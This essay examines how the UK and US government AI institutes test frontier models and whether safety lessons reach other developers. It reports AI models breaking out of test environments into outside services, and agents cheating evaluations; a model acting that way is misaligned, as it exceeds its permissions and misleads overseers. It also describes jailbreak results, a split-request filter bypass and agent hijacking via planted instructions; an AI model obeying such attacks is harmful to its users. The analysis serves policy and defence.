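# The US and UK AI Institutes' Turn to National Security and the Sharing of Safety Lessons

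## The two institutes and how a lesson can pass between developers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Both date from 2023 and had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025, when their governments renamed them and tied them more closely to national security. The US body changed its name again in autumn 2026. The companies whose models they test, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete with one another and keep much of their work secret, so an institute that tests several companies' models can see whether a weakness in one also appears in another, which no single developer can do.

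Developers build similar systems by similar methods, so it seems likely that they make some of the same mistakes. If each developer discovers the same failure only by experiencing it, that failure harms companies and other people several times. Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 illustrate the problem. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 6 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test and exploited a flaw in an outside service. The causes may have differed, but the two cases raise the question of whether anyone was in a position to pass a warning from one company to the next, and whether the institutes' turn towards security made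 that harder. Secrecy rules and narrower remits could have had that effect, but so could a shortage of money, changes of leadership, politics, or the developers' own reluctance to share.

### What the institutes may and may not do

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three jobs from the start: testing advanced AI systems, doing safety research, and helping information move between governments, companies, academics and the public. The same paper says the institute is "not a regulator", is not responsible for decisions about releasing models, and does not intend to certify any system as safe.

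Ministers have not changed that arrangement. A member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, and the government's reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), did not commit to any. eWeek reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually come. But the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) shows that on 30 November the Prime Minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help.

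Access to unreleased models therefore depends on goodwill, which can lapse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and could gain one only through legislation. They cite reporting from September 2026 that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

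AISI also cannot make a developer fix the problems it finds. In a June 2026 Lords debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer complained that AISI had found ways around the protections of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both. It is unclear from the complaint how much Anthropic had fixed by then, but nobody in the exchange suggested that AISI could have stopped the launch, and the peer was asking for a law to give it that power.

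CAISI's formal position is even weaker. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the body's newest name, describes CAISI's work as making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations, developing guidelines, and helping industry write voluntary standards. No statute sets out these duties. As a result, according to the news site Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

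In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would not give the center new powers, but under the draft text from the House Science Committee (2026), the Secretary of Commerce "may" commission a study that would include advice on any further authority the center should have.

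### Four steps from a failure to a second developer

The institutes mostly do evaluations, which systematically test what a model can do and how well its protections hold. A pre-deployment evaluation is one done by an outside body before the model's public release. Much of the testing concerns safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. For instance, a developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or add a filter that checks what users type and what the model answers. When the model is released, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

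A lesson is knowledge of how a model or safeguard failed, why it failed, or what fixed it, in a form that another developer can use. A test score on its own is not a lesson, since it tells a rival nothing about what to change. Lesson sharing means that the lesson gets from the developer where the failure occurred to at least one other. Telling a company about a hole in its own product is useful, but it is only part of the way there. The whole passage takes four steps:

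1. The institute finds a failure.
2. It tells the developer concerned.
3. Someone puts the finding in a form that fits other models.
4. A second developer receives it.

Suppose developer A protects its model with a filter that reads each message by itself. The filter blocks a request for a program that steals saved passwords. Before the model is released, a tester at AISI asks for the program in pieces, with one message requesting a function that reads a file, the next a function that compresses it, and the last a function that sends it to a distant server. The filter passes every message because each looks harmless by itself, and the tester then combines the functions. After repeating the method on other topics, the tester is confident that the flaw is real.

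AISI then tells developer A what it found and shares transcripts of the conversations. This is routine work. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI assesses safeguards with companies and suggests improvements, and that it had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Developer A might respond by making its filter read the whole conversation.

The transcripts would be of little use to developer B, because they show wordings that happened to get past one particular filter. B needs the general point that a filter which judges messages one at a time will miss a request spread over several. It also needs the repair, and perhaps a set of split requests to try on its own product. Writing this takes some judgement, because somebody has to work out whether the weakness belongs to A's product or to the whole approach. The surest way to find out is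 to try split requests on other models, and an institute with access to several developers can do this far more easily than developer A, which mostly lacks that access.

### The routes to the second developer

A public report is the most obvious way to deliver the result, since anyone can read it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of test results, and CAISI's research blog has a post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. But a description of how to beat a filter also helps people who want to beat it, so a responsible author waits until the flaw is fixed or leaves out detail. The more detail the author leaves out, the less B can learn. B might learn from a report on trends that filters of this sort often fail, but not how. Developer A's system card can also serve as a public report, if A chooses to describe the flaw there.

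Guidance and standards are further removed from the original incident. NIST could write "test filters against requests split over several messages" into a guideline without mentioning A. An international network of institutes has also produced a set of key practices and open questions on measurement, according to a NIST news list. Guidance tends to be slow to write, and B may ignore it if it is voluntary.

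Shared test software would let B discover the flaw itself. AISI gives away Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. If AISI added the split requests to a public test set, B could run them overnight without needing to know whose filter had failed first. This seems to address the worry about commercial secrets well, but it only works for failures that testers can turn into an automatic test.

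A private briefing, such as a call from AISI staff to B's safety team, can be quicker and fuller than any of these. The remaining route is through another government's institute, which then has to reach the developer by one of the other means. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement, made when both institutes still had "safety" in their names, to test models jointly and to share research insights and model access. AISI has since made arrangements with Australia and Germany. The American link probably matters most for lesson sharing, because most of the leading developers are American and CAISI is meant to be their main point of contact in the US government.

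### Where the split-request flaw could get stuck

Commercial confidentiality was the first obstacle. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what firms tell each other, and proposed the institute as a "trusted intermediary" for that reason. But an intermediary has to keep the trust of both sides. Suppose AISI can't explain the flaw properly without explaining how A's filter works. If AISI passes this on and A objects, A can legally give AISI less access next time. The institute therefore has a reason to be discreet even where nobody has imposed secrecy. Companies may also withhold information from the start. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* lists fear of leaking trade secrets among the reasons a developer might fail to alert the authorities.

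Classified information, by contrast, is information that the state restricts by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know. If the tester had split up a question about a weapon instead of a password thief, the questions and the expert judgement that the combined answer would work might be classified, and engineers at B without clearance could not read them. The general point about filters need not be secret, but an official would have to separate it from the secret part and approve its release, and B might launch its model before that happened. This has become a practical matter for CAISI, whose May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

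Testers with a narrow remit would miss some lessons. NIST has CAISI concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A tester with those instructions has no reason to check whether a request for help with harassing a neighbour gets past a filter when it is split up. The loss might be small for this flaw, since the same filter would fail on a cybersecurity request and the repair would cover both. The loss is greater for failures that occur only in subjects outside the remit, such as a model treating job applicants differently by race.

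A shortage of staff is another obstacle. Testing a model before launch has a deadline, while rewriting the finding for other developers does not, so an overstretched team will probably drop the rewriting first. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *About*. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and its staff at less than a third of AISI's. The Associated Press, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, puts CAISI's funding at about $10 million. The difference appears to come from a government loan that Transformer includes.

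### What would show that sharing had fallen

Counting publications is a start but a poor measure by itself, because an assessment that only ranks a model's abilities adds to the count without helping anyone fix a safeguard. There would be better evidence of a reduction in sharing if an institute used to publish a certain kind of finding in enough detail for another developer to act on, then stopped publishing it or left out the detail. The end of a joint testing arrangement would also be evidence, as would system cards that no longer describe an institute's findings. The best evidence would come from the developer receiving the lesson, such as a statement by developer B that it had changed its filter because of a flaw in developer A's, but developers have little reason to volunteer this.

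If sharing did fall, the publication record should look somewhat different depending on the cause. AISI took its security title in February 2025 and CAISI lost "safety" from its name that June, so if the new framing was the cause, useful findings should have become rarer in both countries from about then. If the cause was a shortage of money, CAISI should have published little before the renaming as well as after. A political order would more likely have stopped publication suddenly. Commercial secrecy predates both new names and should have kept much the same things out of print in 2024 as in 2026. Because there are only two institutes and several causes can operate together, this comparison can make one explanation more plausible than another but can't prove which is right.

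The private briefing is the hardest part to judge. If AISI told developer B about the split requests, B could fix its filter within a week without the public hearing of it. B would not want to advertise its flaw, A would not want to be named, and AISI would want both to keep cooperating. An opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, reports that AISI's staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements. Members of Parliament have also had trouble getting access. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The lack of any public sign of a warning is therefore weak evidence that none was given. The evidence is stronger if a second developer later suffers the same failure, though that developer may have been warned and not acted.

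## What the institutes shared before the renaming, 2023 to January 2025

The British and American governments announced their institutes in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Over the next fourteen months, the institutes published a fair amount about how they tested models and how the models scored, but they shared detailed findings mostly with the company whose model had failed. This was less sharing than their founding promises suggested, and any decline after the renamings has to be measured against it.

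### What the founders promised

The UK government promised in AISI's founding paper that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, private companies, other countries and the public. It suggested that academics and members of the public might get a way to report harms and vulnerabilities in released systems, that companies might get a way to disclose information to bodies responsible for public safety, and that governments would exchange information with each other. Ministers pointed out that cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety already had similar arrangements.

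The list had no procedure for passing a lesson from one company to another. On this, the government said only that AISI "could" act as an intermediary, and it made the channels voluntary. So AISI had permission and some encouragement to warn a second developer, but no duty to do so and no agreed form for the warning.

CAISI began closer to standards work. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that the White House placed the new body inside NIST to help develop standards. In May 2024 the Commerce Department published a strategy for it. Its remit covered national security, public safety and individual rights, according to *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), a notice from the American National Standards Institute.

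NIST also announced that month that CAISI would bring the institutes of several countries together near San Francisco. They met in November 2024 and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members later ran joint tests. The network let governments compare methods, but developers were not members.

### The agreements of 2024

The two institutes began by putting their own relationship in writing. UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), a statement by the British technology secretary, reports that she and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had signed a memorandum on 1 April. The UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), says the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on research, look into exchanging staff,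 and share information "across the breadth of their activities".

Under that last promise, the institutes would share only in accordance with national laws, regulations "and contracts". The summary does not specify which contracts, but the most likely ones are the institutes' agreements with developers. If AISI had promised Anthropic to keep something confidential, the memorandum would not have allowed AISI to tell CAISI.

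The institutes did share some information quickly. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the Anthropic model released in June 2024, quotes Anthropic's statement that AISI had tested a near-final version and passed the results to CAISI. The post speculates that AISI had only shallow access, since Anthropic would probably have mentioned anything deeper. The depth of access affects what a tester can pass on. Someone who can only send prompts to a model and read the replies may find that a safeguard fails without learning why.

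CAISI got its own access to models that August. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which the parties later renegotiated. Each company would give CAISI access to its major new models before and after release, and would work with it on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. CAISI planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with AISI.

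According to the announcement, this feedback would go to the company that made the model. NIST did not mention passing anything between OpenAI and Anthropic, and it published no contract terms, so an outsider can't tell whether CAISI was free to pass on what it learned. The terms might have allowed CAISI to describe a weakness without naming its source, or they might have forbidden it to disclose anything learned during a test. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so CAISI's access depended on goodwill, as AISI's did.

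### What AISI kept back from the start

AISI set out its publication policy in February 2024, a year before it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential and publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information.

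Commercial secrecy was therefore one of several reasons for silence. AISI said it hid its methods because of the risk of manipulation, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. But the test questions that would help a second developer find a flaw are the same ones the institute wants to use on that developer's next model, and it can't easily share them and still rely on the results. This conflict would exist even without trade secrets or security concerns.

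The same document contains an example of what AISI could publish when none of these worries applied. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, and asked a language model to act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career. They then changed the parents' occupations. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, the figures were 13% for diplomat and 74% for historian.

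AISI did not name the model, but other developers hardly needed the name to use the finding. A developer could write similar profiles in an afternoon, based on what AISI had published, and test whether its own model had the same bias. The finding was only part of a lesson because it did not include a cause or a fix.

AISI was much vaguer about safeguards. Working with the company Faculty AI, it found that users could get past a model's protections immediately with basic prompting, or in a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods. It did not describe the prompts. So the easiest finding to act on came from the study of social bias, the kind of subject a remit limited to security would exclude.

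### The first results, on models without names

In May 2024, AISI published its first technical results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It tested five models that were already publicly available and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

AISI tested cybersecurity skills with "capture the flag" challenges, which involve retrieving text hidden in a computer system. It used 83 challenges meant for high-school students, 12 for university students, and 10 that it had commissioned privately so that the answers could not have been in any model's training data. The best models solved more than half of the high-school set but made little progress on the university set. AISI also asked the models more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology, and most did about as well as human experts.

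The safeguard results were the most relevant to other developers. AISI wrote a separate attack for each model, tuned it on a few questions and tried it on others it had held back. Under attack, every model it tested complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts. AISI also tested the attacks with harmless questions on similar subjects and found no substantial drop in the models' accuracy. A user who got past the safeguards could therefore probably expect correct answers.

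A developer could learn from this that its competitors' safeguards were as weak as its own, but it got little help in strengthening them. AISI explained that the attacks either put the question into a fixed template or rewrote it in a few steps, and it illustrated one known method, telling the model to begin its reply with words of agreement. It did not print the attacks it used or analyse why they worked. It sent each developer detailed findings about that developer's own model.

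The colour names also made comparison harder. Without any attack, most of the models complied with few harmful requests, but Green complied with up to 28% of AISI's private ones. If Green's developer had known which competitors' models refused more reliably, it could have learned something from those companies.

### The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

AISI said in October 2024 that it had run several pre-deployment tests and begun joint testing with CAISI. In November, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two institutes published results from parallel tests of the same model for the first time. The model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October.

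NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* explains that the institutes ran separate tests in biology, cybersecurity, software development and safeguards, and gave Anthropic the findings before release. Most of the capability scores were close to those of existing models. For example, the upgraded Claude solved 32.5% of CAISI's 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. These scores might have interested a competitor, but they didn't reveal any flaw to fix.

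The full technical report has far more on safeguards. It was published by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves. AISI had earlier used a publicly known technique to write an attack against the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack got that version to comply at the first attempt with 98.7% of the requests AISI took from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. AISI then ran the same attack, without adjusting it, on the new version, which complied with 77.8% of the requests at the first attempt and 97.8% within five attempts.

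A second attack used a simple template against Claude working as an agent, meaning it could use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. The template raised the share of harmful tasks that Claude went along with from 12.9% to 84.4%. Another public attack worked less well on the new version than on the old one, so the safeguards had improved in at least one respect.

CAISI reused AISI's attack on the June model and tried it alongside three variants of public attacks. It had another language model grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of answers got the lowest grade. Under each of the four attacks, at least half got a 4 or a 5. This is a clear case of the cooperation the memorandum's signatories intended, since one institute found a way past a safeguard and the other used it a few months later to check a new model.

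It is less clear whether the finding helped Anthropic. The institutes did not say when AISI told the company about the attack, and Anthropic may have heard too late to change the upgraded model. If it heard in time, private feedback was not enough to get the weakness fixed even in the next version of the same product, and there is less reason to expect that a warning to a competitor would have worked.

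The printed report would have given that competitor good reason to rerun old attacks on every new version of its model, and to test its agents as well as its chatbot. It could have used HarmBench and the public part of AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks that AISI had developed with the security company Gray Swan AI. But the institutes suggested no repairs, and they replaced the names of the attacks with labels such as "Known Attack #1", so the competitor would have had to guess which of the many public techniques they meant.

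The institutes also left out an easy comparison between Claude's safeguards and those of OpenAI's models. They had measured Claude's capabilities against GPT-4o and o1-preview, but they published safeguard results only for the two versions of Claude. The report therefore does not show whether OpenAI's models had the same weakness. The institutes said their results agreed with earlier research on other public systems, and they may have made the comparison privately.

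### The joint report on o1

The second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December and was less useful to other developers than the first. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers biology, cybersecurity and software development but includes no tests of safeguards. The institutes did not explain the omission, but in the full report US AISI and UK AISI (2024) noted that their version of o1 lacked some of the protections planned for release, so testing its safeguards might have revealed little about the finished product.

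The model solved 45% of the same 40 public cybersecurity challenges, including three cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. The best of the others solved 35%. In software development, the model scored almost as well as the best alternative on CAISI's tests but worse on AISI's, with 50% compared with 67% for the best alternative.

In NIST's summary, o1 solved 36% of the tasks that AISI rated at "apprentice" level, ten points behind the best competitor, but in the full report the two were tied at 46%. Someone who read only the summary would have come away with an unreliable, and possibly wrong, idea of how o1 compared.

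The developers' own documents did not fill the gap. OpenAI wrote in its o1 system card that the institutes had tested a version of the model, but that their evaluations were "not included in this report". This may be because OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, almost two weeks before the institutes published. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, which appeared four weeks before the results of the joint testing, likewise recorded that the testing had taken place.

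### Tests that any developer could run

CAISI's work on agent hijacking in January 2025 was more useful to other developers than either joint report, because any company that sells agents has this problem. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An assistant asked to summarise an inbox might read a message telling it to forward the user's files to a stranger.

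In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the institute's staff reported that trying an attack only once understates the risk, because a model can respond differently each time. When they repeated their attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for developing AI. The staff also recommended looking at the success rate of each type of attack separately, so that developers could see where to concentrate their defences.

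Both points apply to any agent, and developers could also get the code. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* is a modified version of AgentDojo, a test suite that researchers at ETH Zurich built. CAISI released the modified version to help people study hijacking and defences against it. A developer could test its own agent, change the defences and test it again, but it would have had to invent the defences itself.

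Part of AgentDojo-Inspect connects the tests to Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. AISI had made Inspect public by May 2024, after using it to produce the results on the five unnamed models, according to its *Fourth progress report*. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to a model and a way of scoring the answers, so a developer can use another organisation's test without rebuilding the supporting software. CAISI did this when it adapted the public cybersecurity challenges for the o1 evaluation, and it corrected errors in some of them.

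An important limitation of Inspect was that AISI could release the software without releasing its test questions. AISI did not publish the chemistry and biology questions from May 2024, or the 115 requests about crime that it drew on to test Claude. Developers therefore received a good way to run tests, plus the tests that AISI and others were willing to make public. This was still useful, particularly for a small company with no evaluation team, but it did not tell anyone what AISI had found with the private questions.

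American guidance also reached every developer, but it was more general. In July 2024 CAISI published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which covers general-purpose models that people could use to cause harm, and it published a revised draft in January 2025. The guidance advised developers to anticipate misuse before building a model, measure the risk before release, and respond to signs of misuse afterwards. A developer could use it to check its safety process for gaps, but not to learn which attack had just worked on Claude.

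### Security work before the security names

Security was part of AISI's work from the start of these fourteen months. The UK government put both safety and security within AISI's scope in the founding paper. It argued that only governments could run national-security evaluations, because the work needed very sensitive knowledge, and it expected AISI to draw on defence and intelligence experts. By February 2024, AISI had made chemical and biological misuse and offensive cyber capabilities its two priorities within misuse. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, helped write the requests about crime.

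CAISI moved in the same direction in November 2024, when it founded the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several US agencies who would test models for such risks together. In the o1 evaluation, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The institutes still published the results, so the involvement of security agencies did not by itself end public reporting.

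But AISI became more guarded about biology before it was renamed. In May 2024 it published scores in four areas of chemistry and biology, identifying the models only by colour. In November and December, when the reports named Claude and o1, AISI stated that it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time", and only CAISI's appeared. CAISI had less to withhold because it had relied largely on LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical laboratory research. AISI gave no reason for withholding its findings. It may have feared revealing which model would help most in making a weapon, or a developer may have objected to being named beside the result.

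## The new names and remits of 2025

In 2025 both governments changed their institutes' names and remits. British ministers dropped bias from AISI's remit and added more work on crime, but AISI already did most of the work they described. The US Commerce Department changed CAISI's purpose more, by giving it jobs in competing with China and opposing foreign regulation. Neither government announced a new limit on publication, so if the new remits reduced lesson sharing, they did so indirectly, by changing what testers looked for or whom they had reason to please.

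### The British announcement

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced AISI's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on defence and foreign policy. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

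In AISI's founding paper of 2023, the UK government had planned a wider set of tests, in four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** help with cybercrime, weapons, persuasion or large-scale disinformation.
- **Societal impacts:** bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, psychological harm and effects on democracy.
- **System safety and security:** how well safeguards work and how attackers get past them.
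- **Loss of control:** a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention.

Both lists include weapons and cyber-attacks. Fraud and child sexual abuse are new in 2025, although the Home Office had already helped AISI write test questions about crime. Disinformation is missing from the 2025 examples, but Kyle also spoke of people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which could cover it.

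Ministers made only one outright exclusion, saying that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This narrowed AISI's remit only on bias, since freedom of speech was not among the four areas of 2023. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies for discrimination. He did not say whether these programmes would have the same access to unreleased models as AISI. Without it, they could study bias only in products already on sale.

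The press release does not mention loss of control. Kyle raised it ten days later, in the letter and in a written statement to Parliament. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He called AISI "critical to this mission". Loss of control therefore stayed within the remit as a general warning, without a list of things to test.

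"Security" also had a different meaning in the new name than in the founding paper. In 2023 the government defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and disruption, and AI safety as preventing harm from AI, deliberate or accidental. By those definitions, a model that helps someone commit fraud is a safety problem. In 2025 ministers classed it as a security problem, by which they now meant national security and crime. Some readers, including Jennings-Trace in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, took the name more literally and saw a shift towards cybersecurity, but most of the government's examples had little to do with protecting computers.

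Kyle changed AISI's work in two ways. He set up a criminal misuse team to do joint research with the Home Office, starting with ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. He also instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This instruction could have led AISI to share more safety lessons, because anyone can download an open model, so AISI can test one without asking its developer for access and has less reason to keep the results private.

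The ties to defence and security bodies were less novel. The government named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's research organisation), the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle's letter describes the collaboration with the defence laboratory as already under way, and the founding paper had promised to draw on defence expertise. Closer ties could still make sharing harder if more of AISI's test questions came from people with classified knowledge. The National Cyber Security Centre might make sharing easier, since it regularly advises companies on security.

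Ministers also said less about who would receive AISI's findings. In AISI's founding paper, the government had promised to share them with private companies, among others. In February 2025 it mentioned evidence for policymakers and research "shared with our allies". It did not withdraw the promise to companies, and may have left it out because the announcement was short. But a minister who saw warning other developers as a main purpose of AISI would probably have mentioned it.

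### Job cuts and new wording at NIST

The American institute had a more difficult start to 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January but left the institute in place. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, and Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that neither body had a permanent leader.

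On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and concluded that the AI institute was "gutted". Meyer put the expected cuts at up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Probation typically lasts a year, and the AI institute was new enough that most of its staff were still on probation.

The cuts on 3 March were much smaller. Axios (2025) reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, none of them technical staff, and that 42 of the 73 worked in the offices that handle subsidies for semiconductor factories. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same total. Neither outlet says how many of the other 31 worked at the AI institute. If Axios was right about technical staff, the people who tested models kept their jobs, and that round did not bring the predicted gutting. Some may have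 resigned after weeks of expecting dismissal, but these reports do not count resignations.

In the same month, NIST changed its research agreement with members of the AI Safety Consortium, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that helped the institute with guidelines and tests. Meyer reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up about a year earlier, while Elon Musk's company xAI had not. The consortium matters for lesson sharing because it was one of the few places where competing developers worked with the institute at the same time.

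*Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED article reprinted by EMEA Tribune, describes the new agreement. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also dropped the development of tools for labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from. Instead, it told members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" and asked one working group for testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI.

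Other writers repeated the story without adding much confirmation. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) credits WIRED for it. Biometric Update adds that NIST distributed the agreement in early March, but also claims that NIST told scientists to remove all references to these subjects from their objectives. That claim is stronger than WIRED's, which concerns a list of expected skills. WIRED's version is probably safer because it describes particular changes to the text.

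It is unclear how much the new wording affected research, and WIRED was unsure whether it would much affect most researchers' work. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a non-profit that worked with the institute, thought the changes came more or less straight from the White House. She was not surprised that the institute had to rewrite its plan "to continue to exist". If she was right, the new language may have protected some of the old work. An anonymous researcher at another partner organisation feared that algorithms that discriminate by income or other characteristics would now go unchecked.

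The consortium itself kept "safety" in its name until May 2026, when NIST renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the group would now focus on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation, according to The National (2026). So NIST still had outside partners working on tests more than a year after it changed the agreement.

### The American announcement

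The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, gave CAISI its new name and a list of duties. NIST's strategy of May 2024 had based the institute's work on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Lutnick began by complaining that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was a strange one to make about the institute, which had never had the power to regulate anyone.

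Many of CAISI's duties were not new, such as writing guidelines and making voluntary agreements with developers. The department specified that CAISI would lead "unclassified" evaluations, so nothing in its June 2025 remit suggested that results would be secret.

The change in the subjects of these evaluations was more significant. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which the department did not define beyond giving the examples of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The phrase most likely means harms that a tester can show with today's models, rather than more speculative ones. Agent hijacking would qualify, because CAISI had already measured how often it succeeds. The risk that a model might escape human control in a few years would be harder to include. The department introduced its examples with "such as", which leaves room for other subjects, but a manager with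 a small staff would probably start with the three listed.

CAISI was also told to study adversaries' AI systems, which in practice mostly means Chinese ones. It would assess what these systems could do, who was adopting them, and whether they contained backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) or other covert behaviour. American developers could learn from this work because CAISI has no duty of confidentiality to Chinese companies. It can describe a Chinese model's weak safeguards in full, and American developers can check their own models for the same weaknesses. The department also wanted assessments of "the state of international AI competition", but ranking American and Chinese models does not help developers fix their safeguards.

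As the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, CAISI would be well placed to notice when two developers had the same problem. If OpenAI reported a flaw in an agent in March and Google reported a similar one in May, the same office would hear of both. But the department described contact between companies and government, and did not require CAISI to apply what it learned from one company at another. It also told CAISI to "enhance" American innovation. An official with that instruction might warn Google about OpenAI's flaw, since the warning would improve Google's product, or might stay quiet to avoid embarrassing OpenAI.

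CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation had no counterpart in Britain. CAISI would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for US dominance of international standards. This could make it more cautious with other governments. If its staff told a European institute about a serious flaw in an American model, European regulators might use the flaw to argue for stricter rules. Other countries' institutes might also be more careful about what they told CAISI. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that the new role puts the international network of institutes in question, and that CAISI seems interested in "capture" rather than collaboration. The essay concedes that the earlier institute was also partly a way for the US to assert its dominance. CAISI's link with AISI was less exposed to these risks than its links with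 other institutes, because AISI is not a regulator.

### What the AI Action Plan added

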